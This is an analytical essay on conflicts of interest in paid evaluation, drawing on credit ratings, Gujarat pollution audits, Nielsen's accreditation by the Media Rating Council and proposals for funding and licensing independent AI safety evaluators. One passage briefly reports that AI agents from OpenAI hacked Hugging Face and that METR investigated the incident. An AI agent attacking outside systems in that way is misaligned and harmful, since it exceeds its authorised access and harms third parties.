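*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) tests how payment affects ratings by comparing the grades that S&P and Moody's gave the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's grades were lower. After S&P began charging issuers too, its grades rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in the bonds can't easily explain why the difference disappeared, because it should have raised both agencies'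 grades.

Ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its grades only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. The inequality predicts this pattern, since leniency is more attractive when F is larger or the client has more to gain.

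Higher grades can still be accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), by the accounting researcher Samuel Bonsall, found that the more optimistic grades from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits. After the switch, those agencies also became more accurate and timely than investor-paid agencies at predicting default. Bonsall attributes this to the private information an agency gets through a contract with the issuer. If he is right, S&P was too harsh before 1974 because it lacked that information.

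The two findings are compatible, and it is hard to say how much of the rise each explains. Bonsall's account fits weak borrowers fairly well, since private information probably matters more for a doubtful bond than for a safe one. It explains the link to fees less well, because there is no obvious reason for an issuer that pays more to also have better news to share. Anyone designing a payment system for AI evaluation should consider both effects, since a developer that hires its own evaluator may open its files more readily but may also expect favorable treatment in return.

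Later evidence is less favourable to the agencies. Research summarised by the journal Review of Finance compared ratings across asset classes and found that the errors "follow the money", with agencies giving the most generous grades to whichever class earned them the most at the time. In 2005 the agencies made two and a half times as much from structured finance, which includes bonds backed by bundles of mortgages, as from corporate bonds. Banks could also take a bundle to another agency if the first refused it a top grade, as Kalkar and colleagues note in arguing against letting developers choose who assesses them.

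The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends having bond issuers pay for their own ratings. It points out that even among mortgage-backed bonds, those with higher grades defaulted less often over ten years than those with lower grades, so the agencies ranked the bonds in roughly the right order. But many investors had treated a top grade as a promise that default was very unlikely, and they needed the actual risk to be that low. An AI safety evaluation that decides whether a developer may release a model also has to get the level of risk right.

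### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The 1974 study relied on a historical accident, but in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, researchers changed the payment system deliberately. State rules required certain polluting plants to have yearly environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They left about half the plants under the old rules as a comparison group.

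For the rest, they changed several things at once. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover honest measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent engineers repeated the readings at a random sample of plants, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

In the comparison group, which kept the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the engineers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Because a regulator could act on these more accurate reports, the plants they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most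 of the reduction coming from the dirtiest ones.

In terms of the inequality, random assignment removed the gain from leniency, and repeat visits raised the chance of exposure. If an overseer rechecks one evaluation in five and always spots leniency, the expected cost in the earlier example rises from $0.5 million to $2 million, which would outweigh the gain even if the developer still chose the evaluator. The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the rechecking. It also gives no grounds for expecting the same result from a scheme that copies only the central payment.

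Neither study shows whether AI evaluation is biased, or by how much. The engineers in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney and get a number that both sides had to accept, and bond researchers could wait to see who defaulted. There is no agreed true value for checking a finding about whether a model would help with a biological attack, and everyone hopes there is never an attack that settles the question. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and a good supply of auditors, whereas a handful of companies build the leading AI models and few outsiders can test them well. The direction of the pressure carries over to AI, as does some evidence that changing how private measurers are assigned and checked can relieve it.

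### The money behind today's measurements

Nielsen's most important customers have historically been on both sides of the market, the television networks and their advertisers, according to *Is television dead?* (Cohen, 2014). Critics at the time said Nielsen depended too heavily on the networks' fees to be trusted. Steve Hasker, a senior Nielsen executive, replied that it made no difference to Nielsen whether an advertisement ran on NBC or on Twitter.

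He had a point about individual networks. Nielsen sells the same figures to everybody, so if it overstated NBC's audience, it would annoy NBC's rivals and the advertisers, who also pay. The arrangement protects less well against an error that raises every network's count, because only the advertisers would have reason to object. Even so, no AI evaluator has a comparable mix of customers.

Arena, the company that ranks AI models by users' votes, comes closest to the situation of S&P after 1974. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates that Arena's revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million in June 2026, nine months after Arena launched its first paid product. The money comes from private evaluations, which Arena prices by the number of prompts and votes a customer uses, and the customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to The Information. Arena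 therefore earns more when the companies at the top of its public ranking test more models with it. It now also sells a service that chooses which company's model answers each request, which gives it an interest in where customers send their business.

Sacra thinks that Arena is really selling its neutrality, since developers would stop paying for evaluations if they believed that others could buy a better rank. This gives Arena a strong reason to avoid crude favouritism, because L in the inequality would be most of the company's value. The argument is weaker when Arena sets rules that suit all its large customers, because everyone can read the rules and there is no secret favour to expose.

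The non-profit METR has the strictest rule on payment. It runs on donations, apart from a small part of its income that comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted funding from an AI company and now refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. The rule on employees' donations used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, a collection of short posts, METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from developers' staff as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

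METR does accept free use of the companies' models. In the summer of 2026 it investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that OpenAI paid no fee but supplied free credits for its models, and that the investigators used about $400,000 worth. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, adds that the model they used was from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

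Credits used in an investigation do not enrich the investigator, so they are a milder conflict of interest than a fee. Barnes noted, however, that several developers also gave METR free access for its general research, and an organisation that plans its year around such gifts has something to lose. METR has been unusually frank that its work also depends on good relationships with companies. During the Hugging Face investigation, its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* makes a similar admission about a pilot study of several developers, which let participants leave silently.

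So an evaluator that refuses money sets the fee to zero, but the inequality remains. F is now the value of another invitation, which may be more than $2 million to an evaluator whose purpose is to study unreleased models.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it believes a healthy evaluation industry has to support itself financially. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, accepts no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and removes staff with a financial interest from the work. These rules are sensible, but even when a fee doesn't depend on the result, the developer can still decide whether to give the evaluator another contract. Apollo seems to regard its policy as provisional, since it says that other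 mechanisms may look promising once the field has matured.

Donors also bring conflicts of interest. Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark, lists the larger grants it has received, with dates and amounts, on its *Funders* page. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That is roughly 96% of all the sums listed. Coefficient's main backers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Anthropic named Moskovitz among its investors when it announced its first funding round in May 2021.

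The same announcement named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, as a participant. Tallinn gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025 and is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports both Epoch and METR. Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, also supports both. Much of the philanthropic money that keeps evaluators independent of developers therefore comes from early investors in Anthropic, one of those developers. Moskovitz has reportedly moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle, so he would no longer gain from it personally, but the money available for future grants may still depend on Anthropic's success.

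There is no evidence that any of these donors has tried to change a finding. Their grants mostly fund an organisation's general work, and a donor who wants to help one developer has few ways to do so through a benchmark. The grants might also bias evaluators towards finding danger, because several of these donors give out of fear of what advanced AI might do, and an evaluator that kept finding little to worry about could struggle to renew its funding. Epoch publishes the sums it receives, which at least lets readers judge for themselves. It also lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it holds some AI and semiconductor shares.

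### Letting somebody else pay

The oldest alternative is for buyers to pay, as investors did for credit ratings before the 1970s. Historians of the rating agencies often cite the photocopier as one reason this ended, since investors could copy a rating book instead of subscribing. An AI score is even easier to pass on, so each customer would rather wait for another to buy the evaluation, and published evaluations would be hard to sell.

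Buyers have preferences too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports a study in which ratings leaned towards the position the paying client already held, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might notice. An AI customer that has already built its business on one model might likewise prefer to hear that the model is safe. Insurers are a better prospect because an insurer that covers harm from an AI system loses money when an evaluator is too generous. This gives it the kind of opposing interest that advertisers have in television. But it would presumably care only about harms that somebody can claim for, and would try to exclude the largest.

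Governments already fund their own institutes and support METR through grants and contracts. Public funding means that evaluators don't rely on a developer for their next contract, but a minister then decides who gets funded next year. The renaming of the British and American institutes shows that ministers have their own priorities. Government pay scales also make it hard to hire in a field where developers bid up salaries. One compromise is the model used by the Health Effects Institute, an American research body on air pollution funded jointly by the Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers. Separate committees, independent of both sponsors, oversee its research and review the results.

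A developer could also hand over a large sum once and give up control of it. Meta did something like this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, or about $22 million a year. The trust holds the members' contracts, and Meta can't dismiss a member without the trustees' consent. But when the money runs out, the board depends on Meta to add more, as it has done. An endowment that spent 4% of its value each year would need about $540 million to provide the same income permanently. The largest developers could afford that, but none has yet agreed to give it.

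A compulsory levy avoids this reliance on goodwill. Kalkar and colleagues draw on several precedents for collecting money from an industry and spending it independently of that industry, and these precedents differ in important ways.

| Precedent | Who pays | Is payment compulsory? | Who does or chooses the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (US) | Listed companies and broker-dealers | Yes | The board inspects audit firms; companies still hire their own auditors |
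| Drug application fees (US) | Drug companies | Yes | Staff of the Food and Drug Administration |
| "Skilled person" reviews (UK finance) | The firm under review | Yes, when the regulator orders one | The regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | No | Board members under contract to the trust |
| International Accord (garment factories) | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | Only for brands that sign | The Accord's secretariat and country programmes |
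| Health Effects Institute (US) | Vehicle makers and the government | No | Independent research and review committees |

None of these arrangements collects compulsory fees from a whole industry and uses them to assign private assessors. The accounting board is a natural model for collecting the money, but its levy pays for the overseer, so auditors still have a conflict of interest with the companies that hire them. The British reviews let a regulator choose the assessor, but only for one firm at a time. The Gujarat experiment, which ran for two years, is still the nearest working example of assigning assessors.

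### The pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues published their plan for such a fund in November 2026. The fund would pay independent verification organizations, the term in US laws and bills for outside bodies approved to assess AI systems. A legislature would first have to require developers to pay in advance and penalize those that don't. Each developer's fee would depend on how much work it is likely to create, based on the number of its model families and major updates and how complicated they are to assess. Businesses that use other companies' AI would join later.

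The money would go to an administrator in which neither developers nor evaluators have a say. A public body would approve its budget and fees, and outside accountants would audit it every year. Most of the money would presumably pay for ordinary evaluations. The administrator would also keep a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block a repeat. The rest would fund shared test methods, new evaluators, public reports and the administrator's running costs.

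When a system needed an evaluation, approved organisations would bid by submitting a plan of what they would test and how. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first reject plans that were technically weak or came from teams without the right expertise or security, and only then compare prices. If several bidders remained, it would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The developer could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not propose an evaluator it preferred.

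The evaluator would collect its fee in stages, for example after gathering the data and after delivering the final assessment. The fee would not depend on whether the result was favourable or how many failures the evaluator found. The administrator would not see the findings, which would go to the developer, the body that licenses evaluators and, where necessary, a regulator or court. The licensing body would review some evaluations at random and others after complaints, and its reviews would influence which evaluators got later work.

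The design is careful when judged against the inequality, because a pleased developer can no longer bring the evaluator more work, and the reserve and the random reviews raise the chance that someone catches a lenient report. Its one weakness is that the administrator would sit inside the licensing body, though under separate governance. An evaluator that upset that body might lose both its licence and its income. Keeping the administrator there would save some money, but full separation looks worth the expense.

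### Objections

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between releases at the leading developers at about two months. At the invented fee of $2 million, six evaluations a year would cost each developer $12 million, or $60 million for five developers. Adding a third for the reserve and everything else brings the total to $80 million, which is less than Sacra's estimate of Arena's annual revenue. The real price could be several times higher, especially for evaluations that need a lot of computing. METR's credits suggest that model use could be a large expense. If a fund bought $400,000 of it for each investigation, much of the levy would go back to the companies that paid it, so it would be better for the law to make developers supply the computing free.

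Capture is harder to rule out. A handful of companies would provide nearly all the money, giving them a strong incentive to lobby over the fees and the rules. This can happen openly, as it does with American drug fees. Congress has to renew those fees every five years, and before each renewal the Food and Drug Administration negotiates with the industry over how quickly it will review applications. A fee formula written into law and a reserve that survives a late renewal would reduce the industry's leverage, but they would do little about political capture. Kalkar and colleagues themselves list political and ideological conflicts among the unsolved problems.

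Choosing an evaluator for each new model could also be too slow. If bidding and selection took six weeks and a developer released a model every two months, the evaluation would barely begin before the next model appeared. The administrator could instead assign an evaluator to each developer for a fixed term, perhaps two years, and then assign a different one. The evaluator would learn the company's systems and could start work on each new model at once. It would also grow friendly with the staff, but this seems acceptable because the developer would have no say in the evaluator's next assignment.

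Supporters and critics both worry about the shortage of expert evaluators, which probably limits what a fund could do soon more than any other objection. METR's website lists fewer than 30 technical staff, excluding leadership. Barnes wrote that fundraising limits METR's recruiting because AI companies pay so much. A fund with a steady income might help, but training enough people would take years. Random assignment does little good when only two or three teams can do the work. It could do harm if weak teams are included, because a clean report from a team that missed a danger looks the same as one from a team that correctly found none. Kalkar and colleagues would phase in the requirements as methods improve and license each evaluator only for particular kinds of work. This seems sensible, though it would slow the scheme's growth.

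Even a fund with enough good evaluators might not get accurate findings. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuer payment inflates ratings but argues that ending it would not be enough to make them accurate. An evaluator with guaranteed work has no reason to be lenient but also little reason to be thorough. Gujarat dealt with this by rechecking readings and paying for accuracy. The AI plan includes rechecks, but it could pay for accuracy only where a second evaluation gives a reliable answer, which is not yet the case in much of safety testing.

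Bonsall's finding raises a different worry, that a developer will tell an outside evaluator less than it tells a firm it has hired. Kalkar and colleagues have a good answer, which is to let the evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information. This works only if an inconclusive report has consequences, because a developer that can release the model anyway has no reason to fear one.

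Many of the bodies in this plan do not exist, and too few companies build leading models for an experiment on the scale of Gujarat. A smaller test could use the method of the 1974 study. For a year or two, the developer of each major model could choose one evaluator and a neutral party could assign another, with both evaluators committing to their methods beforehand. If the chosen evaluators consistently found fewer problems in the same models, that would be the first direct evidence of how payment affects AI evaluation. Both evaluators would need identical access, since otherwise their findings could differ because the developer had told one of them more.

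## How the accreditation of television and radio ratings works

Since 1964, American ratings services have paid for audits by accountants they don't choose. This gives auditors little reason to be lenient, because the service they audit can't choose to hire them again. But the Media Rating Council (MRC), which runs the system, can't make a ratings company apply for accreditation or stop anyone from buying ratings that fail to earn it.

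### The Harris hearings

In 1960 Oren Harris, chairman of the House commerce committee, opened an investigation into the accuracy of broadcast ratings. Statisticians who advised the committee in 1961 thought the leading services' methods were broadly defensible. The committee's investigators then checked whether the firms followed those methods. One small service could not produce the records behind its published ratings. At larger firms, the investigators found careless fieldwork and data adjustments that subscribers didn't know about.

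Around the start of 1963, the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business claims, announced consent orders with the best-known ratings services: Nielsen, Pulse and the American Research Bureau (later Arbitron). The firms admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop overstating the accuracy of their figures and to present them as estimates. The orders covered only what the firms said about their ratings, so someone still had to decide what counted as a competent survey.

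Harris's public hearings ran from March 1963 to September 1964, according to the trade site PPC Land. Before they ended, broadcasters set up the Broadcast Rating Council, now the MRC, and its first minimum standards took effect on 31 March 1964. In July the Justice Department told the National Association of Broadcasters that it saw no breach of antitrust law. By the time Harris's committee reported in January 1966, the industry was already running an alternative to legislation. *Written Testimony of George W. Ivie* (2009), by the MRC's chief executive, quotes the committee's report as calling a law "not advisable", because enforcing one would burden the government and probably achieve no more than "effective industry regulation".

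This was a reasonable bet at the time, because the American Research Bureau, later renamed Arbitron, competed with Nielsen in local television. A station or agency that distrusted one service could turn to the other. That competition helped make the system Congress accepted in 1966 work, but it ended when Arbitron left television at the end of 1993. Nielsen has had no rival of similar size in local television since.

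### From application to vote

A ratings company applies for accreditation of a particular product, and the MRC accredits local services market by market. The company must first disclose its methods, including much that it would otherwise keep private. Customers are entitled to know how it drew its sample, what share of people responded, how the panel compares with the population, how it edits the data and fills gaps, and which published reports contained errors.

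An accounting firm then audits the service under contract to the MRC. When Ivie testified, Ernst & Young did all the audits of services that rely on samples, with a team that did nothing else. The auditors examine recruitment, meters or diaries, data processing, the final calculations and any work the ratings company has contracted out. Their reports can run to 400 pages.

Next, MRC members with an interest in the medium form an audit committee. They go through the draft with the auditors, read the ratings company's reply and receive a recommendation from the MRC's staff before they vote. Their vote is advisory and goes to the chief executive, the full radio or television committee and finally the board, which makes the decision. A chief executive who disagrees with the committees must call a board meeting to discuss the difference. An accredited service goes through a new audit every year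 and must submit any major change of method.

The accreditation process can take years. The Media Rating Council (2026) reports that Cuende, which measures outdoor advertising, completed a preliminary audit in August 2021. The MRC reviewed Cuende's first full audit in March 2024, and the company withdrew in June 2026, still unaccredited.

| Outcome | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | The service meets the standards and makes the required disclosures | Comscore's national and local television ratings, March 2024 |
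| Denial | The service applied and did not get accreditation | Nielsen's local people meters, May 2004 |
| Hiatus | Audits stop while the company changes its method, for up to two periods of six months | Nielsen's radio diaries, June 2026 |
| Suspension | The MRC removes accreditation over serious breaches or operational faults, and the company tries to regain it | Nielsen's national television ratings, September 2021 |
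| Revocation | The MRC withdraws accreditation, and the company must pass a new audit to get it back | Nielsen's 154 diary-only television markets, 2010 |

### Who votes, and what stays secret

Each member organisation has one seat on the board. In 2009 there were about 115 members: broadcasters, cable and internet companies, publishers, advertisers, agencies and trade associations. Members paid $12,500 a year, or half that if their revenue was under $10 million, so dues brought in at most about $1.4 million. Companies that produce ratings, such as Nielsen, may not join, and they pay the MRC only the direct cost of their audits.

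PPC Land reports that an audit can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and that smaller firms complain about the expense. The complaint is fair for a company with one modest product, but the expense matters much less in national television, where competing with Nielsen costs far more than any audit.

The members' own interests are a more awkward problem. The committee members are mostly senior researchers, and Ivie says the voting rules limit the influence of any one company or part of the industry. But many members work for networks and stations whose income depends on the ratings they judge. If a network's researcher votes against a method that lowers the network's measured audience, outsiders can't tell whether the method is bad, because they can't read the audit.

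Members sign confidentiality agreements, and the MRC may announce its decisions but not discuss the findings unless the ratings company and the auditors agree. Ivie defends this because the reports contain trade secrets, and companies would presumably disclose less if rivals could read them. But the secrecy can keep people outside the council from learning why a service lost accreditation. In 2010 the MRC withdrew the accreditation that Nielsen's diary service had held since 1965, in the 154 markets where Nielsen measured television only with diaries. Next TV's *Media Rating Council Yanks Accreditation for Nielsen Diary Markets* reports that an MRC official, when asked for the reason, said, "We don't go public with that information." A car dealer buying airtime in one of those markets could learn that the ratings had lost accreditation, but not whether they were too high or too low.

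The MRC has since become somewhat more open. It now publishes its accreditation letters, and a list of its decisions every quarter.

### The bill to make accreditation compulsory

In 2004 Nielsen started using people meters for local ratings in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, although the MRC had denied them accreditation. Some broadcasters campaigned against the change. Senator Conrad Burns of Montana, who had once run a network of radio and television stations, responded in 2005 with the FAIR Ratings Act. As he described it at the hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *S. 1372, The FAIR Ratings Act* (2011), the bill would have compelled Nielsen to submit to the MRC's auditors and accept changes if it fell short of minimum standards, without involving any government agency.

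Burns mainly argued that Nielsen was "the only game in town", so customers with serious doubts about its figures had nowhere else to go. He thought the MRC should have the power because its members were those customers. He also doubted that voluntary cooperation would last once Congress stopped paying attention. He had a local grievance too, because every television market in Montana still relied on paper diaries, a method he said had not changed since the 1950s.

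Nielsen opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and give its clients a veto over new methods. The MRC did not ask for the power either. Ivie told the senators that the bill raised antitrust and liability questions, and that a blanket ban on selling unaccredited ratings would be a mistake. He hoped a voluntary code of conduct would get Nielsen to complete an audit, and show customers how a new method would change the ratings, before launching the method.

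Burns was right that Nielsen's customers had no alternative. Nielsen's objection was also sound, because many of those customers were broadcasters whose audiences it measured. The bill would have given broadcasters on the council legal power over a method that might lower their own reported audiences. Ivie's proposal avoided this by requiring an audit before launch but not a passing result. Buyers would have learned what was wrong with the local meters in time to argue about prices, and Nielsen would still have decided whether to launch.

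The bill never became law, and Burns lost his seat in 2006. His doubt about voluntary cooperation proved well founded. The MRC's board adopted the code in December 2008, after a Justice Department review and about three and a half years after the code was drafted. Accreditation remained voluntary, and a year later ratings companies were still signing up to the code.

### The 2021 suspension

During the pandemic Nielsen stopped sending staff into panel homes, so it could not recruit new households or repair meters in the usual way. Networks complained that Nielsen's ratings showed their audiences shrinking while people stuck at home were watching more. In May 2021 the MRC concluded that Nielsen had undercounted national viewing. Estimates of the shortfall among adults aged 18 to 49 ranged from 2% to 6%. The following month the MRC reached a similar conclusion about 56 local markets. Viewing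 in some of them was as much as 9% higher than Nielsen had reported, according to Next TV's *Nielsen Underreported Local Viewing During the Pandemic, MRC Says*.

In the earlier illustration, a programme with a rating of 2.0 earned about $100,500 per spot, so a 4% undercount would have cost it about $4,000 per spot. The Video Advertising Bureau estimated that about $39 million in revenue was at stake for each rating point missed. That estimate comes from the sellers who were claiming the loss, but the MRC's own analysis supported their underlying complaint.

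In August Nielsen asked for a hiatus, which would have let it work on its panel without a finding against it. The MRC refused, and on 1 September its board voted to suspend accreditation of the national and local services, according to AdExchanger's *MRC Strips Nielsen Of Its National, Local TV Accreditation*. The local service had also left out homes that watched television only over the internet, and Nielsen admitted that this had biased its figures, according to S&P Global (2021). Such homes made up nearly 30% of the total in some markets.

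A Nielsen spokesman said that the suspension would "not impact the usability of our data", and networks and agencies did continue to use it to buy and sell advertising. They also promised to start making deals based on rival ratings, and were more willing to consider Nielsen's competitors than before. Comscore earned accreditation for its own national and local ratings in March 2024. Yet Nielsen kept most of the market, so the suspension seems to have strengthened its customers' bargaining position without moving much of their business to competitors.

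To regain accreditation, Nielsen had to fix the faults and go through another audit. It tightened its checks on incoming and outgoing data, and promised to explain changes in method to a new MRC subcommittee before making them, as TV Technology's *Networks, Nielsen React to MRC Accreditation Loss* reported. The MRC restored its national accreditation in April 2023, shortly before the yearly upfront ad sales. AdExchanger's *Nielsen Wins Back Its Accreditation For National TV Ratings* noted that this covered only the traditional national panel, not local ratings or Nielsen One, its newer cross-platform service.

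It is hard to say how much of the repair was due to the MRC. Angry customers, new rivals and the end of lockdowns would all have pushed Nielsen in the same direction. A later episode is easier to read. In September 2025 the MRC told Nielsen that it would have to make four improvements to keep accreditation for its combination of panel and device data. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Releases Update on the MRC-Accredited Nielsen National Big Data + Panel* (2026) lists them:

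- an independent source for estimates of how many homes have each type of equipment
- a more accurate model for assigning viewing to people of different ages
- simpler weighting with less sampling error
- a panel with more members from underrepresented groups, such as Spanish-speaking households

To meet the first demand, Nielsen adopted an outside survey in February 2026, and it scheduled the changes to its model and weighting for the end of August. The demands in this case were specific, and Nielsen acted on them and kept its accreditation throughout. But the MRC did not tell the public about the problem until March 2026, six months after it had told Nielsen. By then the ratings had shown viewing by people aged 25 to 54 falling by an average of 10% from a year earlier, according to MediaPost's *MRC Blows Whistle On Nielsen Big Data + Snafu*. Council members could take account of the problem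 when they negotiated, but advertisers outside the council had much less information.

### Radio in 2026

In large American cities, Nielsen measures radio with the portable people meter, a small device that panel members carry to pick up inaudible codes in broadcasts. In September 2026 the MRC revoked accreditation for these ratings in Baltimore, Jacksonville, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh and denied it in 18 other markets. It published the decisions in a memorandum late on a Friday in October (Jacobson, 2026, *MRC Yanks PPM Accreditation From Four Markets*).

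The audits behind these decisions are confidential, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Earlier cases suggest trouble with the panels. In 2012 five other markets lost accreditation because of what the MRC called weak internal controls and falling performance, according to Research Live's *Arbitron’s PPM loses accreditation in five markets*. Ten years later the MRC put eight markets, including Baltimore, under special monitoring because their panels were getting worse, according to *Media Ratings Council To Monitor Eight PPM Markets For Performance Declines* (Venta, 2022). Philadelphia, Pittsburgh and Jacksonville were not among the eight, so either the decline spread or something else went wrong there.

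The 18 denials probably changed less than it might seem, because the Media Rating Council's list already showed 18 metered radio markets as unaccredited in August 2026, including New York, Boston, San Francisco and Washington. New York, the largest radio market in the country, was also missing from the 28 accredited markets in the Media Rating Council's *Nielsen Audio PPM Accreditation Letter* (2024). If the other 24 markets in that letter have kept their status, 22 of Nielsen's 46 metered markets now lack accreditation.

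The decisions are unlikely to have a large effect on buying, though Jacobson thought they could affect it in several large markets. After the 2012 withdrawals, only nine of the 48 metered markets had accreditation, and stations and agencies still used the meters' ratings to buy and sell advertising. When the MRC revoked accreditation for seven smaller markets in 2025, Nielsen said that clients were continuing to trade on the data. New York has no accredited metered ratings, so buyers there cannot insist on them.

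The faults may also affect television ratings. MediaPost's *MRC Revokes, Denies Nearly Two Dozen Nielsen PPM Markets* (2026) notes that Nielsen uses data from the portable meters in its national television ratings to estimate how many people are watching together. An accredited product can therefore depend on data from a service that has lost or been denied accreditation in many markets, and only the audit would show whether this matters.

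Smaller radio markets still rely on diaries, which currently have no accreditation. Nielsen is replacing some of the paper diaries with a survey that people fill in on their phones. It began in April 2026 with about 10% of the sample, according to Radio Ink's *Nielsen Audio Diary Goes On Six Month MRC Accreditation Hiatus* (2026). On 23 June the diary service began a six-month hiatus from accreditation to speed up the work. The MRC describes the service during the hiatus as "unaudited and unaccredited". Nielsen told clients that their ability to trade on its ratings "remains completely unchanged".

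Both statements are accurate, and together they show how little a buyer loses in practice when accreditation lapses. The hiatus makes practical sense because auditing a method that changes every month would waste money, but it also removes the auditors when a new method is most likely to go wrong. The analyst Ed Papazian, commenting on MediaPost's *Nielsen Audio Updating Methods, Puts Diary Accreditation On Hiatus* (2026), wrote that the old diaries overstated listening time and understated how many people a station reached. He asked whether anyone had checked the phone survey against meters, a question the auditors would be well placed to answer in an ordinary year.

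### When accreditation matters

Accreditation has more influence in digital advertising. PPC Land counts roughly 110 accredited products, many of them services that check whether an online advertisement appeared on screen or whether the viewer was a bot. Buyers and sellers often make accreditation a condition of what they will pay for. They can do so because several firms sell similar checks, and a firm that loses its accreditation can lose business. The MRC uses similar procedures for radio ratings, but radio buyers have no second metered service to switch to.

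A measurer can leave the process even where rivals exist. Meta withdrew some of its content-safety controls in 2025, and the MRC recorded a revocation. Nielsen's rival VideoAmp abandoned its audit in June 2026, although Daily Research News' *VideoAmp Withdrawn from Accreditation, MRC Confirms* (2026) says VideoAmp will reconsider in 2027. Three months after it withdrew, the US JIC recertified VideoAmp as a national currency. Nielsen also withdrew the advertising part of Nielsen One in June 2026, pending new methods. A company that expects a bad audit can therefore leave to avoid a formal denial, and outsiders can't distinguish it from one that leaves for innocent reasons.

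The audits still help when nobody can switch providers. Ivie argues that staff work more carefully when they know an auditor may check their work, which is plausible, though he has an interest in believing it. Networks used the 2021 findings to press for repairs, and a buyer who knows that a panel has too few young people can argue for a different price. Disclosure helps most when readers can act on it, and large networks and agencies can do far more than a small station. An accreditation scheme for AI evaluators would have the same limit if developers could keep citing an evaluator that had failed, or if the only team able to run a particular test declined to apply.

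Some customers have turned to the courts instead. Cumulus, a large owner of radio stations, sued Nielsen in 2025, complaining that it had to buy local ratings to get complete national ones. It later stopped subscribing, and its stations disappeared from the published ratings for metered markets, as Country Aircheck's *May 2026 PPM Ratings* (2026) noted. Cumulus won an injunction, which a federal appeals court upheld, and in September 2026 Nielsen asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling (Coats, *Nielsen Seeks Supreme Court Intervention In Cumulus Battle*, 2026). The injunction concerns how Nielsen sells its ratings and doesn't make them more accurate, but Nielsen has to obey it, which isn't true of the MRC's decisions.

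## Who licenses AI evaluators

In 2026 three American states passed laws on outside AI evaluators, but none both approves evaluators and requires developers to use them. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but no public body there approves auditors. California will approve and register evaluators but won't require any developer to hire one. Connecticut will approve up to five for a trial that is voluntary for developers. Approved evaluators in California or Connecticut could therefore end up like accredited ratings services whose customers are free to disregard the accreditation.

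### What the states have enacted

| Law | Who approves evaluators | Must developers use one? | Main dates | How an evaluator loses its status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No | Rules due by 1 January 2028 | Suspension or termination, under procedures the agency has yet to write |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency keeps a register | No, but only registered auditors may do certain audits | Register opens by 1 January 2029 | Removal for a violation, after notice and a chance to fix or contest it |
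| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | Yes, every year, if they are large frontier developers | Audits start on 1 January 2028 | It has no official status to lose |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection | No | 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 | The commissioner suspends or revokes approval |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 sets out how the Government Operations Agency should designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) sets a January 2028 deadline only for the application rules, criteria and procedures. Stan described that date as the deadline for certifying IVOs, but the first designations could come later.

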